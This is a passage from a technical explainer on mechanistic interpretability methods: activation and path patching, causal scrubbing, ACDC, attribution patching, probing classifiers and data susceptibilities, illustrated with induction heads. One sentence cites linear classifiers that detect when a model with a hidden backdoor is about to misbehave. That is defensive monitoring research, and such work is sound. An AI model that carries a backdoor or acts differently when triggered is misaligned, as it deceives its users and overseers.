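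Patching can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the behaviour continues without it. For two heads in series, the results depend on the prompts, but the two tests agree for the pair of prompts above. In the corrupted run, restoring the previous-token head's output lets the induction head attend to position 3 again, and restoring the induction head's output supplies the result directly. Corrupting either head's output in the clean run breaks the prediction.

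Now suppose the corrupted prompt begins with "Captain Delrick". Patching in the previous-token head's clean output marks position 3 as preceded by "Mor", so the induction head attends there and copies "rick". This lowers the logit difference instead of raising it. Patching the previous-token head's corrupted output into the clean run still removes the match and ruins the prediction. A researcher who patched only clean into corrupted would conclude that the previous-token head does not help. In fact it is necessary but not sufficient, because the induction head needs both a match and the right token to copy.

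Two induction heads in parallel lead to a different disagreement. If each adds 1.75 to the logit difference, together they account for the rise from 0.5 to 4.0. Restoring one in the corrupted run gives 2.25, as does corrupting one in the clean run. By logit difference, each head therefore accounts for half the rise in either direction. Logit differences of 0.5, 2.25 and 4.0 correspond to probabilities of 0.62, 0.90 and 0.98 for "vath" against "rick". Measured by probability, restoring one head recovers 78 per cent of the difference, while corrupting one loses only 22 per cent, even though the heads behave identically in both experiments.

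### Tests of the induction hypothesis, path by path

Patching a previous-token head can change the queries, keys and values of every layer-1 head at once, as well as the final logits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small works out who receives something in a sentence, introduced path patching to test a single connection. The researcher chooses a sending head and one or more receivers, such as the key input of an induction head, and saves the activations on both prompts. They then run the clean prompt with the sender's output taken from the other prompt and every other head frozen at its clean output. This gives the input the receiver would have if only its direct connection to the sender had changed. Finally, the researcher runs the clean prompt again with that input inserted at the receiver and measures the logit difference. Freezing the other heads blocks indirect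 effects through heads between the sender and the receiver. In a two-layer model, there are no such heads between a layer-0 head and a layer-1 head.

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, developed a related method called *causal scrubbing*. A researcher hypothesizes which inputs a component depends on, and the test replaces the component's other inputs with their values on a different text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay the same. Redwood's 2022 post *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The model's previous-token head was 0:0 and its induction heads were 1:5 and 1:6. These numbers are unrelated to those in the sixteen-head model that Wang and colleagues labeled.

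The team measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to improve predictions beyond what bigram statistics provide. The loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. The team used this difference of 0.053 as the scale, so a hypothesis scores 100 per cent if the loss stays at 0.160 and zero if it rises to 0.213, though scores can fall outside that range.

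The simple account of induction makes three claims. The induction heads' values come from the token embeddings alone, their queries do too, and their keys come from the previous-token head. Together these restored only 35 per cent. The team then relaxed the account step by step:

| What the induction heads may read | Values | Queries | Keys | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings for values and queries, the previous-token head for keys | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
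| Also the other layer-0 heads, with attention patterns taken from another text | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Also the true attention of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, but with those three heads treated as always attending to the current token, for queries | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
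| Also a short list of cases in which the previous-token head looks elsewhere, for keys | 97% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

The largest single gap was in the queries. Several layer-0 heads in Redwood's model attend mostly to the current token and add a transformed copy of it to the stream, and the induction heads read that copy along with the original embedding. Scrambling the output of these layer-0 heads does damage, which is a reason to count such heads as part of an induction circuit. This is relevant to the disputed current-token head 0:5 in the sixteen-head model but doesn't settle its status, because the evidence comes from a different model.

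Some of the researchers who wrote the induction-heads paper had predicted roughly these figures, including the 35 per cent. The simple account identifies the correct heads and the main connection between them, but it leaves out many of the other signals those heads use. The fourth row restores the most loss, but it lets four heads run unaltered and explains little about what they do, so the team preferred the more specific versions that followed it.

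*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), also from Redwood, tested almost the same claims on a model of the same design. It generalised path patching to any set of paths by giving every path its own copy of the input, so that each can receive either the original text or the replacement. On the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts, the simple account explained 64 per cent for values, 49 for queries, 53 for keys and 28 for all three together. Letting every layer-0 head pass on the token at the relevant position raised the combined figure to 49 per cent. The figure for keys rose only to 56, which suggests that the induction heads also use tokens further back.

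The values scored 90 per cent in the Redwood post and 64 per cent in the study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues because the two studies used different measures and different sets of tokens. The Redwood post compares average losses on a selection of tokens, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the absolute change in loss at each token, using all tokens. If one token's loss falls by 0.5 and another's rises by 0.5, the average loss stays the same, but the average absolute change is 0.5. The absolute change is better for testing whether a hypothesis reproduces what the model does, though the average loss is enough for testing whether it accounts for how well the model performs.

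### When other heads make up for a loss

A common objection to ablation is that other parts of a model may do the same job as the part removed. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found such redundancy in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on short sequences of images. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, and the model must give its label. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so the model can't memorise them. The model reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and all eight heads in its second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads.

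Removing the strongest of these eight heads lowered accuracy to about 98 per cent, and removing any one of the others made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then removed all the second-layer heads but one. The strongest head alone also reached about 98 per cent, and several others did well on their own. How well a head did alone closely matched its induction score. Someone who had only removed heads one at a time might have concluded that seven of the eight play no part in induction.

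Accuracy exaggerates this effect, because a head can supply a good share of the logit difference without affecting whether the right answer comes first, as with the two parallel heads above. Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads in the first layer. Each was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads better-than-chance accuracy, so the circuit does not consist of fixed pairs of previous-token and induction heads.

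In larger models, heads may also change what they do when another head is ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), from DeepMind, reports that when researchers ablate one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer seems to take over its function. As a result, two measures of a component's importance agree less than one would expect: how much its output directly changes the scores, and how much worse the prediction gets without it.

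This kind of self-repair needs a later layer. In a two-layer attention-only model, only the final normalization and the unembedding come after layer 1. When a researcher removes an induction head there, the outputs of the other layer-1 heads don't change, and the change in logits is close to the removed head's own contribution. Removing a layer-0 head, however, can change the output of every layer-1 head. Testing heads in groups as well as singly largely answers the objection. A researcher can test every subset of sixteen heads, but has to guess which groups to try in a model with hundreds.

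### Clamping activations during training

The model forms more induction heads than it needs, and the extra heads seem to speed up learning. Singh and colleagues retrained it eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one active in that layer from the start. Every version learned the task, but the sudden drop in loss came later than with all eight heads active.

They also used interventions to ask why the drop is sudden. Their method, clamping, fixes some activations throughout training at the values that a finished circuit would produce, while the model learns the rest. A toy problem shows the idea. Three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ must reach target values, marked with a star, but the loss depends only on their products:

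$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

The gradient for $a$ contains the product of $b$ and $c$. If all three start near zero, every gradient is tiny and the loss stays flat. Once they have grown a little, each makes the others grow faster, and the loss drops abruptly. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at their final values, $a$ approaches its target along a smooth exponential curve with no plateau. A plateau that persists under clamping is therefore a sign that at least two of the parts still being learned depend on each other.

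Singh and colleagues clamped a first-layer head to perfect previous-token attention, but the loss curve changed little. When they supplied that head's whole output, the drop in loss lasted about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000, but there was still a plateau. When they supplied the entire matching operation, so that the model only had to learn to copy, the curve became smooth. When they supplied copying instead and the model had to learn matching, a short plateau remained. It largely disappeared when they also clamped the first layer.

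Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts develop together: the previous-token head's attention and copying, the induction head's matching of queries to keys, and its copying of the label to the output. Most earlier work had concentrated on matching and treated copying as easy. Changing the training data supports separating the two, since adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models.

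Clamping provides causal evidence about learning, which snapshots of a training run can't. But the clamped model differs slightly from the original, because the team had to supply the first layer's output separately from the token embeddings. The second layer normally has to learn to tell the two apart.

### Unnatural states and the choice of measure

Even resampled activations can put the model in a state that no text would produce. For example, patching the previous-token head's corrupted output into the clean run writes "Del" to position 3 as the previous token. But position 3 also contains traces of "Mor", written by other layer-0 heads that attend a little to position 2. A layer-1 head that reads both signals may respond in a way it never does in normal use.

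The conflict is hard to avoid, because if the two signals always agree, we can't tell which one the induction head uses. The objection applies mainly to changes in layer 0, which pass through another head's softmax. It applies less to layer-1 heads in a small model, whose outputs add directly to the final vector. Mixing two similar prompts produces a milder conflict than mixing two unrelated texts, but it tests only the difference between those prompts, so heads that do the same thing on both will seem to do nothing.

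Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied the measure and the way of corrupting the prompt in several published settings and found that the conclusions could change considerably. Percentages need particular care because they depend on the denominator. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that if a model is usually right and very confident, feeding it an unrelated text produces a loss so large that even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100 per cent by comparison. They suggest comparing with a uniform guess instead. They also treat the choice of texts as part of the definition of the behaviour, so a result for induction on repeated names needs a new test before it can be extended to program code.

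### Searching for the connections automatically

The tests so far start from a hypothesis about particular heads. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Starting at the output and working back towards the input, it takes each edge in turn and replaces what passes along it with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then compares the model $G$ with the current subgraph $H$ and with $H'$, which lacks the edge as well. The edge goes for good if

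$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities of the subgraph are from those of the full model, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tests ACDC on induction in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The model's graph has 305 edges. Each of the eight layer-1 heads has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input receives edges from nine sources, for 216 edges. The inputs to the layer-0 heads add 24 edges, the inputs to the model's output add 17, and the links between each head and its own query, key and value add 48. The test used 40 sequences of 300 tokens containing repeated pairs, and counted the divergence only at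 the second token of a repetition.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep, and with a method that ranks heads by an importance score. For circuits of more than about 20 edges, ACDC's matched the full model slightly more closely than the other methods' circuits of the same size. The comparison measures how closely a circuit of a given size reproduces the behaviour, but it can't establish whether the circuit is correct, because no one had specified the correct circuit edge by edge for this model. As a control, the team shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroys the model's ability to do induction. The other two methods were somewhat more likely than ACDC to find a "circuit" in the shuffled model.

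The order in which ACDC visited the heads affected its results on induction. A second toy example shows one way this can happen. Two heads feed a unit that switches on if either of them is active. ACDC removes the first head it tests, because the second is enough to switch the unit on, and then has to keep the second. The same can happen with two parallel induction heads, and the final circuit would then omit one of them only because ACDC tested it first. In GPT-2 small, ACDC also tended to miss heads that work against the correct answer. It found them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads that earlier research had not reported.

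Which kind of ablation worked better also depended on the model. On two tiny transformers that researchers had built to carry out a known program, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly with zero ablation but did poorly with corrupted inputs. Corrupted inputs worked better on a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. At the same threshold, they left 98 edges, while zero ablation left 177 that reproduced the model's behavior much less well.

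### Estimating patches from gradients

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge. That is no trouble with 305 edges, but GPT-2 small has about 32,900 at the same level of detail. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. If $a$ is a component's activation and $m$ the measure, the effect of patching the corrupted value into the clean run is approximately

$$m(a_{\text{corrupted}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}}) \;\approx\; \left(a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}\right)\cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

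One backward pass, the computation that training uses to find gradients, gives the derivative for every component at once. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough for the whole model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) extends the estimate to edges by multiplying the sender's change in output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

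The formula is a linear approximation of how the measure changes, but attention is nonlinear. Suppose an induction head puts 0.98 of its attention on the right position, and the corrupted prompt lowers the score of that position by 6. The attention then falls to 0.11, a drop of 0.87. But the slope of the softmax at 0.98 is 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02, so the linear estimate of the drop is 6 × 0.02 = 0.12. The underestimate gets worse as a head's attention becomes more concentrated, which is a problem for finding induction heads. A variant with integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between the two activations, and in this example it would come close to the true value.

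### How the methods compare now

*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares these methods on common tasks. It varies the unit being replaced (whole components, edges or single neurons) and the replacement (another prompt's activation, the mean or an optimised constant). One score measures how closely circuits of various sizes reproduce the full model's behaviour, and another measures how well a method finds the known edges in a model built to contain a particular circuit. Attribution methods and learned masks, the family that includes Subnetwork Probing, did best at finding circuits. Exact activation patching becomes too slow as models grow. The ranking is little reason to avoid it in a model with sixteen heads, though, because there it is fast and directly measures the effect that attribution patching estimates.

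In 2026 researchers were using the benchmark's methods as standard tools while also working to reduce their errors. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) uses attribution patching on nodes and edges, with and without integrated gradients, to find how a number in a prompt pulls a model's answer towards it. Because the result depends on the measure, the study checks that its measure follows the behaviour before looking for a circuit. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the linear estimate. In the attention example above, a standard second-order term, which allows for the change in slope, would raise the estimated drop from 0.12 to 0.46, still only about half of the true value.

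*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) searches for circuits among a small number of directions in the weights instead of among heads. It found the expected attention paths in deep attention-only models with one head per layer, trained on a task that takes two steps of induction. It also found a few directions that reduce attention to irrelevant tokens and raise accuracy slightly. An algorithm that only keeps or removes whole heads would not have detected them.

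## Training probing classifiers on activations

A probing classifier tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers can use one before deciding which parts of the model matter, whereas scoring, ablating and patching all start from a list of heads or directions to test. For example, if an algorithm depends on the identity of the preceding token at position 3, that identity must be in the residual stream at position 3 when a later head reads it, and a probe can test whether it is there.

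Probing has some advantages over interventions. The model runs normally on ordinary text, whereas an intervention can put it in a state that no text would produce. Redundancy is also less of a problem, since a classifier trained on the residual stream can recover the previous token's identity whichever head wrote it. Probing can also test for quantities that don't correspond to any one output token, such as the number of open brackets. Negative results are useful too, because later heads can't use information that is absent, but low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is too simple to detect it.

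### A linear classifier and its loss

The simplest classifier multiplies an activation $x$ by a matrix $A$, adds a vector $b$ and turns the result into probabilities with a softmax. The loss has the same form as the language model's next-token loss:

$$p(y \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}(Ax+b)_y, \qquad L(A,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The researcher first runs the language model on a collection of texts and saves the activations $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. Training then changes only the classifier's parameters $A$ and $b$, not the language model's weights, so the activations stay fixed. Accuracy on texts not used in training shows how well the classifier can recover the property.

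A linear classifier suits the study of attention heads because heads also read the residual stream through matrices. Any property it detects is therefore in a form that a head could in principle read. A classifier with hidden layers can detect more properties, but it may compute them itself from other information in the stream.

Even a linear classifier can be large. One that identifies one of 5,000 tokens from the 256 numbers in the sixteen-head model's residual stream needs 1,285,000 parameters, more than twice as many as the model's two attention layers combined.

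### Locating the previous token

For induction, the label at each position is the previous token. In "Captain Morvath sailed at dawn", position 3 holds "vath", so its label is "Mor". The researcher trains one classifier on the residual stream before layer 0 and another on the residual stream after it.

Before layer 0, the stream in the sixteen-head model holds only the current token's embedding, so the first classifier can only use bigram statistics to guess the previous token. For example, it can guess "Barack" when the current token is "Obama". Its accuracy on ordinary text might be 15 per cent. If the second classifier reaches 95 per cent, layer 0 must have added information about the previous token. Random tokens make the comparison cleaner, because the current token then carries no information about the previous one, and the first classifier is right only once in 5,000 times.

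The jump doesn't identify the head that wrote the information. Training a separate classifier on each layer-0 head's output helps identify it, and in this model the classifiers for the previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, should be the most accurate. Finding the head that reads the information is harder, because all eight layer-1 heads read the same stream and the classifier's accuracy is the same whether one of them uses the previous token or none does. Nothing overwrites the information, so a third classifier trained on the stream after layer 1 would probably do well too.

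Accuracy is also a poor measure of how strong a signal is. Suppose a head writes the previous token's identity at a tenth of the usual size. A classifier can make up for this with weights ten times larger, as long as little else in the stream varies along the same directions, but an induction head can't because its weights are fixed. In the earlier example with 50 positions, the match's score would fall from 5 to 0.5, and its share of the attention from 0.75 to 0.03. Induction would then fail, even though the classifier could be as accurate as before.

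### What the classifier learns by itself

A high score may reflect the classifier's own ability to learn as well as what the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough classifier with enough training data can learn any task from them. They measure this ability with control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so the classifier could learn the tags only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

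They tested classifiers on ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers instead of attention. A linear classifier predicted the correct part of speech for 97.2 per cent of words and the random tag for 71.2 per cent, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent on the same two tasks, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced part-of-speech accuracy.

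Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to recover from that layer and helps predict the part of speech.

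*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks, that success on random tags comes only from the classifier. It obtained tags by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. This method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, even though other tests in the study had suggested that it was the most selective of those compared. Activations that identify each word already hold much of what a control task requires.

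When studying induction, the classifier is trained to predict the identity of the previous token. Giving each previous token a random label would barely change this task, because the real labels are just as arbitrary. A classifier trained on the activations before layer 0 is a better baseline, as is one trained on the activations of a model with random weights.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a property is to extract as well as how accurately a classifier can extract it. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations, and count the bits needed to send the labels. In one version, the two agree on a training procedure and divide the data into blocks ending at items $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$. The sender transmits the first block without a classifier. Both then train the same classifier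 on everything sent so far and use it to compress the next block. With $K$ possible labels, the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_s}\!\left(y_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}} \mid x_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_s$ stands for the classifier's weights after training on the first $s$ blocks. A property that the classifier can learn from few examples has a short code. A second version counts the bits needed to describe the classifier itself, and it gave similar results.

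Using this second version on ELMo's first recurrent layer, Voita and Titov needed 85 kilobits to encode the real part-of-speech tags and 470 for random tags, although the accuracies were fairly close, at 97.5 and 91.9 per cent. On the word embeddings below that layer, the classifier was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7), since a word's real tag can depend on its context. The code was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267. It was shorter for the real tags with all ten classifier designs they tried, even though accuracy was higher on the random tags with eight of them.

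### Removing a decoded property

Neither selectivity nor code length shows whether the model uses a property. This doesn't matter for a detector, which needs only a reliable sign of the behaviour it is meant to catch. For example, Barez and colleagues describe linear classifiers that detect when a model with a hidden backdoor is about to misbehave, and that rank a triggered input above a normal one more than 99 per cent of the time. But a claim about a circuit needs evidence that later components read the information.

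Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing the property. If a linear classifier predicts a property with two values from the direction $w$, this projection removes what the classifier relied on:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{x\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

After one classifier's direction is removed from the activations, other directions may still carry the property. Researchers therefore train a new classifier on the edited activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until a classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. If the property has more than two values, each round removes several directions. The model then continues its computation from the edited activations.

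They applied the method to BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. In the main experiment, they changed BERT's 768-dimensional final activations while the word to be predicted was visible in the input. Before they removed any directions from the activations, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as the method removes.

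| Property | Classifier accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
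| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The starts and ends of phrases are the clearest examples of information that a classifier can decode but the model apparently doesn't use. The classifier finds them well above the 59 per cent that guessing would give, yet word prediction improves slightly when this information is removed. Removing coarse part-of-speech information does much more harm than removing random directions, which is good evidence that the model uses it. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, because removing them leaves only 30 of the 768 directions and random removal is almost as damaging.

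Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a classifier could decode a property and how much removing it affected the model's predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase boundary results show that a classifier can decode a property accurately even when the model doesn't use it.

The finding about phrase boundaries applies only to the final activations. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, and removing it did the most harm in the middle layers. BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries by the last layer.

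The method removes only what linear classifiers can find, and later layers may rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about coarse parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, classifiers on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Redundancy is a problem here, as it is in ablation, and Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't use a property.

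These objections are weaker for a two-layer model, because only layer 1 can react to a removal made after layer 0. But the method doesn't transfer directly to removing the previous token's identity. A classifier for 5,000 tokens can use all 256 directions of the stream, so the first projection could erase everything, including the current token. Restricting the classifier's matrix to rank 32, the maximum rank of one head's output, would leave at least 224 directions intact. If the induction circuit works as described, this removal should ruin the completion of "Morvath" and do little harm to bigram predictions.

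### Looking for n-gram statistics

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024, *In-Context Language Learning*) used classifiers to study how models learn an artificial language from examples. They generated each language with a random finite automaton, a machine that moves among 4 to 12 states and produces a symbol at each step. A model read 10 to 20 strings from one language and predicted each next symbol. The test languages were new to the model, so it had to infer their rules from the strings.

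If the text ends in "nh", one way to do this is to count the symbols that followed "nh" earlier. In an eight-layer transformer, Akyürek and colleagues had seen an attention head in layer 5 that seemed to do so. It attended to symbols that had followed the same two symbols before. But this attention pattern doesn't show that the model computes n-gram statistics, so they looked for those statistics in its hidden states.

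Akyürek and colleagues trained two-layer nonlinear classifiers on the hidden states of several models, including transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks. Some classifiers took the hidden state at one position and a query symbol, and predicted how often that symbol had followed the preceding one or two symbols, either as a count or as a share of all continuations. Others predicted whether an n-gram had occurred, or whether two hidden states came from the same automaton state. They trained a separate classifier for every layer, model and task, and compared models using the best-performing layer of each.

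All the models encoded the frequencies of single symbols fairly well. For the frequencies of two- and three-symbol sequences, the classifiers had much lower errors on transformers than on the other models, and larger transformers generally did better on three-symbol sequences. For raw counts, transformers had no clear advantage. This is consistent with a model that averages over earlier matches, because attention weights add up to one regardless of the number of matches.

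Using the same kind of classifier on every model partly addresses the concern that the classifier, rather than the model, has learned the task. However, the study has no control task like those Hewitt and Liang propose, and choosing the best layer gives deeper models more chances to score well.

The results for automaton states show why decoding alone can't identify the algorithm. Classifiers also recognised these states better in transformers than in the other models, but the other evidence favours n-grams over reconstruction of the automaton. The layer-5 head did not single out symbols produced from the same automaton state. On a scale from 0 to 1, a large transformer's predictions were 0.36 from the true probabilities, 0.21 from the predictions of a three-symbol n-gram model, and 0.16 from those of a small network that received only n-gram frequencies. The automaton state may be decodable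 simply because recent symbols and their usual continuations reveal a lot about it.

Akyürek and colleagues conclude that n-gram statistics play a key role. Because each method has limits, they base this on the agreement between attention patterns, classifiers and predictions. They also built n-gram heads into other architectures. This raised the accuracy of RetNet, a recurrent-style model, on the artificial languages from 80 to 94 per cent, compared with 92.6 per cent for an ordinary transformer. The result shows that such heads are useful, but it doesn't test whether the trained transformer depends on the statistics that the classifiers found in it. Removing those statistics from its hidden states would test this.

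### Classifiers and interventions on the same model

Several studies from 2026 combine classifiers with activation patching. *For What Reason?* uses them to study how models encode causation and contrast, and *Where's the Plan?* uses them to study how models plan rhymes. In the rhyme study, the position and strength of decodable rhyme information varied considerably between models. The study then uses patching because the classifiers can't show whether a model uses the information it holds, and because peculiarities of the rhyme dataset may have raised the classifiers' accuracy.

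The two methods agree to some extent in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which trains classifiers to predict from a hidden state whether patching that state will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could score well by recognising positions alone. To check for this, the paper also trains control classifiers on labels shuffled among states at the same position. Each classifier's score is again the probability that it ranks a success above a failure, for which chance is 0.5. All 50 real classifiers beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The activations therefore hold information about whether patching will succeed that their position doesn't explain.

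A classifier can also choose what to patch. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a classifier's direction. For a direction $w$ of length one, the new activation is

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{corrupted}} + \big((x_{\text{clean}}-x_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot w\big)\,w$$

Patching a whole activation can give different results from patching only the direction that the classifier found. In one test, the answer texts moved to different letters, and the study patched each activation into the option with the same letter as before. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, patching the whole activation reproduced the expected behaviour much less faithfully than patching the one direction. The whole activation also carries the old answer's text, which probably conflicts with the text now at that letter. A researcher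 who patched only whole activations might have missed the direction's effect.

An intervention guided by a classifier has to be judged by its effect on what the model does. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) removes or inserts the features that a classifier relies on most, but measures the effect on the classifier's decision, so it does not claim that these features affect which token the model predicts.

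## Measuring how components respond to changes in the data

A probing classifier can find only a property that researchers have already labeled, and an ablation tests only the head they choose to remove. Baker and colleagues (ICLR 2026) look for structure without first naming a task. They estimate how each attention head would respond to a slight shift in the training data, for example towards program code or legal opinions.

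The idea comes from physics. A physicist can't inspect every atom in a magnet, but can apply a weak field at one place and measure the effect elsewhere. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer on the method, Elliott and Murfet (2026) simulated a 20-by-20 grid of spins, each pointing up or down, in which neighbours tend to align. They placed a wall down the middle with a one-site gap, then measured the covariance of a single spin in the left half with the total of each half. At moderate temperatures, its covariance with its own half was up to about 25 times its covariance with the other half, so the random fluctuations alone revealed the wall. Near the temperature at which distant spins begin to align, the ratio fell towards 1 and the wall could no longer be detected this way.

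In a language model, the weights correspond to the spins, heads to the two halves, and a token in its context to the single spin. This method moves a head's roughly 33,000 weights slightly in many directions and runs the model on ordinary text, whereas an ablation replaces the head's output entirely. The method also connects a head to the data that formed it. A circuit develops because it lowers the loss on some of the training text, so knowing which text would strengthen or weaken it is evidence about what it does.

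Retraining can also test predictions made from these responses. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the responses to choose how to reweight a small language model's training data, and the reweighting sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit. This result would be unlikely if the responses were only sampling noise.

### The weights around a trained model

Training produces one set of weights, $w^*$, but many nearby sets would predict almost as well. Some changes to a head's weights do no harm, others ruin its predictions, and which are which depends on how the head works. Baker and colleagues describe the neighbourhood with a probability distribution, the local posterior:

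$$p(w) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left\{-n\beta\,L(w) \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

Here $L(w)$ is the average next-token loss. The product $n\beta$, sample size times inverse temperature, sets how strongly the distribution penalizes higher loss, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of an artificial pull towards $w^*$. Without this pull, the distribution would spread over every set of weights that predicts well, including those of models that work quite differently, and sampling from it would be infeasible.

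Baker and colleagues use $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$. If two sets of weights are equally far from $w^*$ and one has a loss 0.1 nats higher, it is then $e^{-3}$, or about one twentieth, as likely as the other. A weight with no effect on the loss would vary with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.06$. The variance is $1/(30H+300)$ in a direction where the loss has curvature (second derivative) $H$, so the loss constrains the weights as strongly as the artificial pull toward $w^*$ only when $H$ reaches 10.

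### Letting one head vary

To study a single head $C$, Baker and colleagues split the weights into $v$, which belong to the head, and $u$, which are all the others. They then define an observable, a number that they can compute for any set of weights:

$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u-u^*)\,\big[L(w)-L(w^*)\big]$$

The Dirac delta $\delta(u-u^*)$ fixes everything outside the head at its trained value, so $\phi_C$ measures the rise in average loss when only the head's weights move. The expected rise, $\langle\phi_C\rangle$, is smaller when the head has more of what Wang and Murfet call "slack", meaning that its weights can move in more directions without raising the loss much.

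The observable uses the loss on all the training text, not on a task such as induction, so the method needs no hypothesis about what the head does. The other half of the procedure, the shift in the data, provides the information about particular kinds of text.

### From a shift in the data to a covariance

Let $q$ be the distribution of the training data and $q'$ that of some other text, for example patents. A mixture with a share $h$ of patents has the distribution and loss

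$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q', \qquad L^h(w) = L(w) + h\,\Delta L(w), \qquad \Delta L(w) = L'(w)-L(w)$$

where $L'$ is the loss on patents alone. The posterior changes with $h$, and so does the expected value of any observable. The susceptibility is the rate of that change at $h=0$, divided by $n\beta$:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}$$

Taken literally, this calls for a new posterior, and a new round of sampling, for every shift. A short calculation removes the need. Write the expected value as a ratio of two integrals, with $\pi(w)$ for the factor that pulls the weights towards $w^*$:

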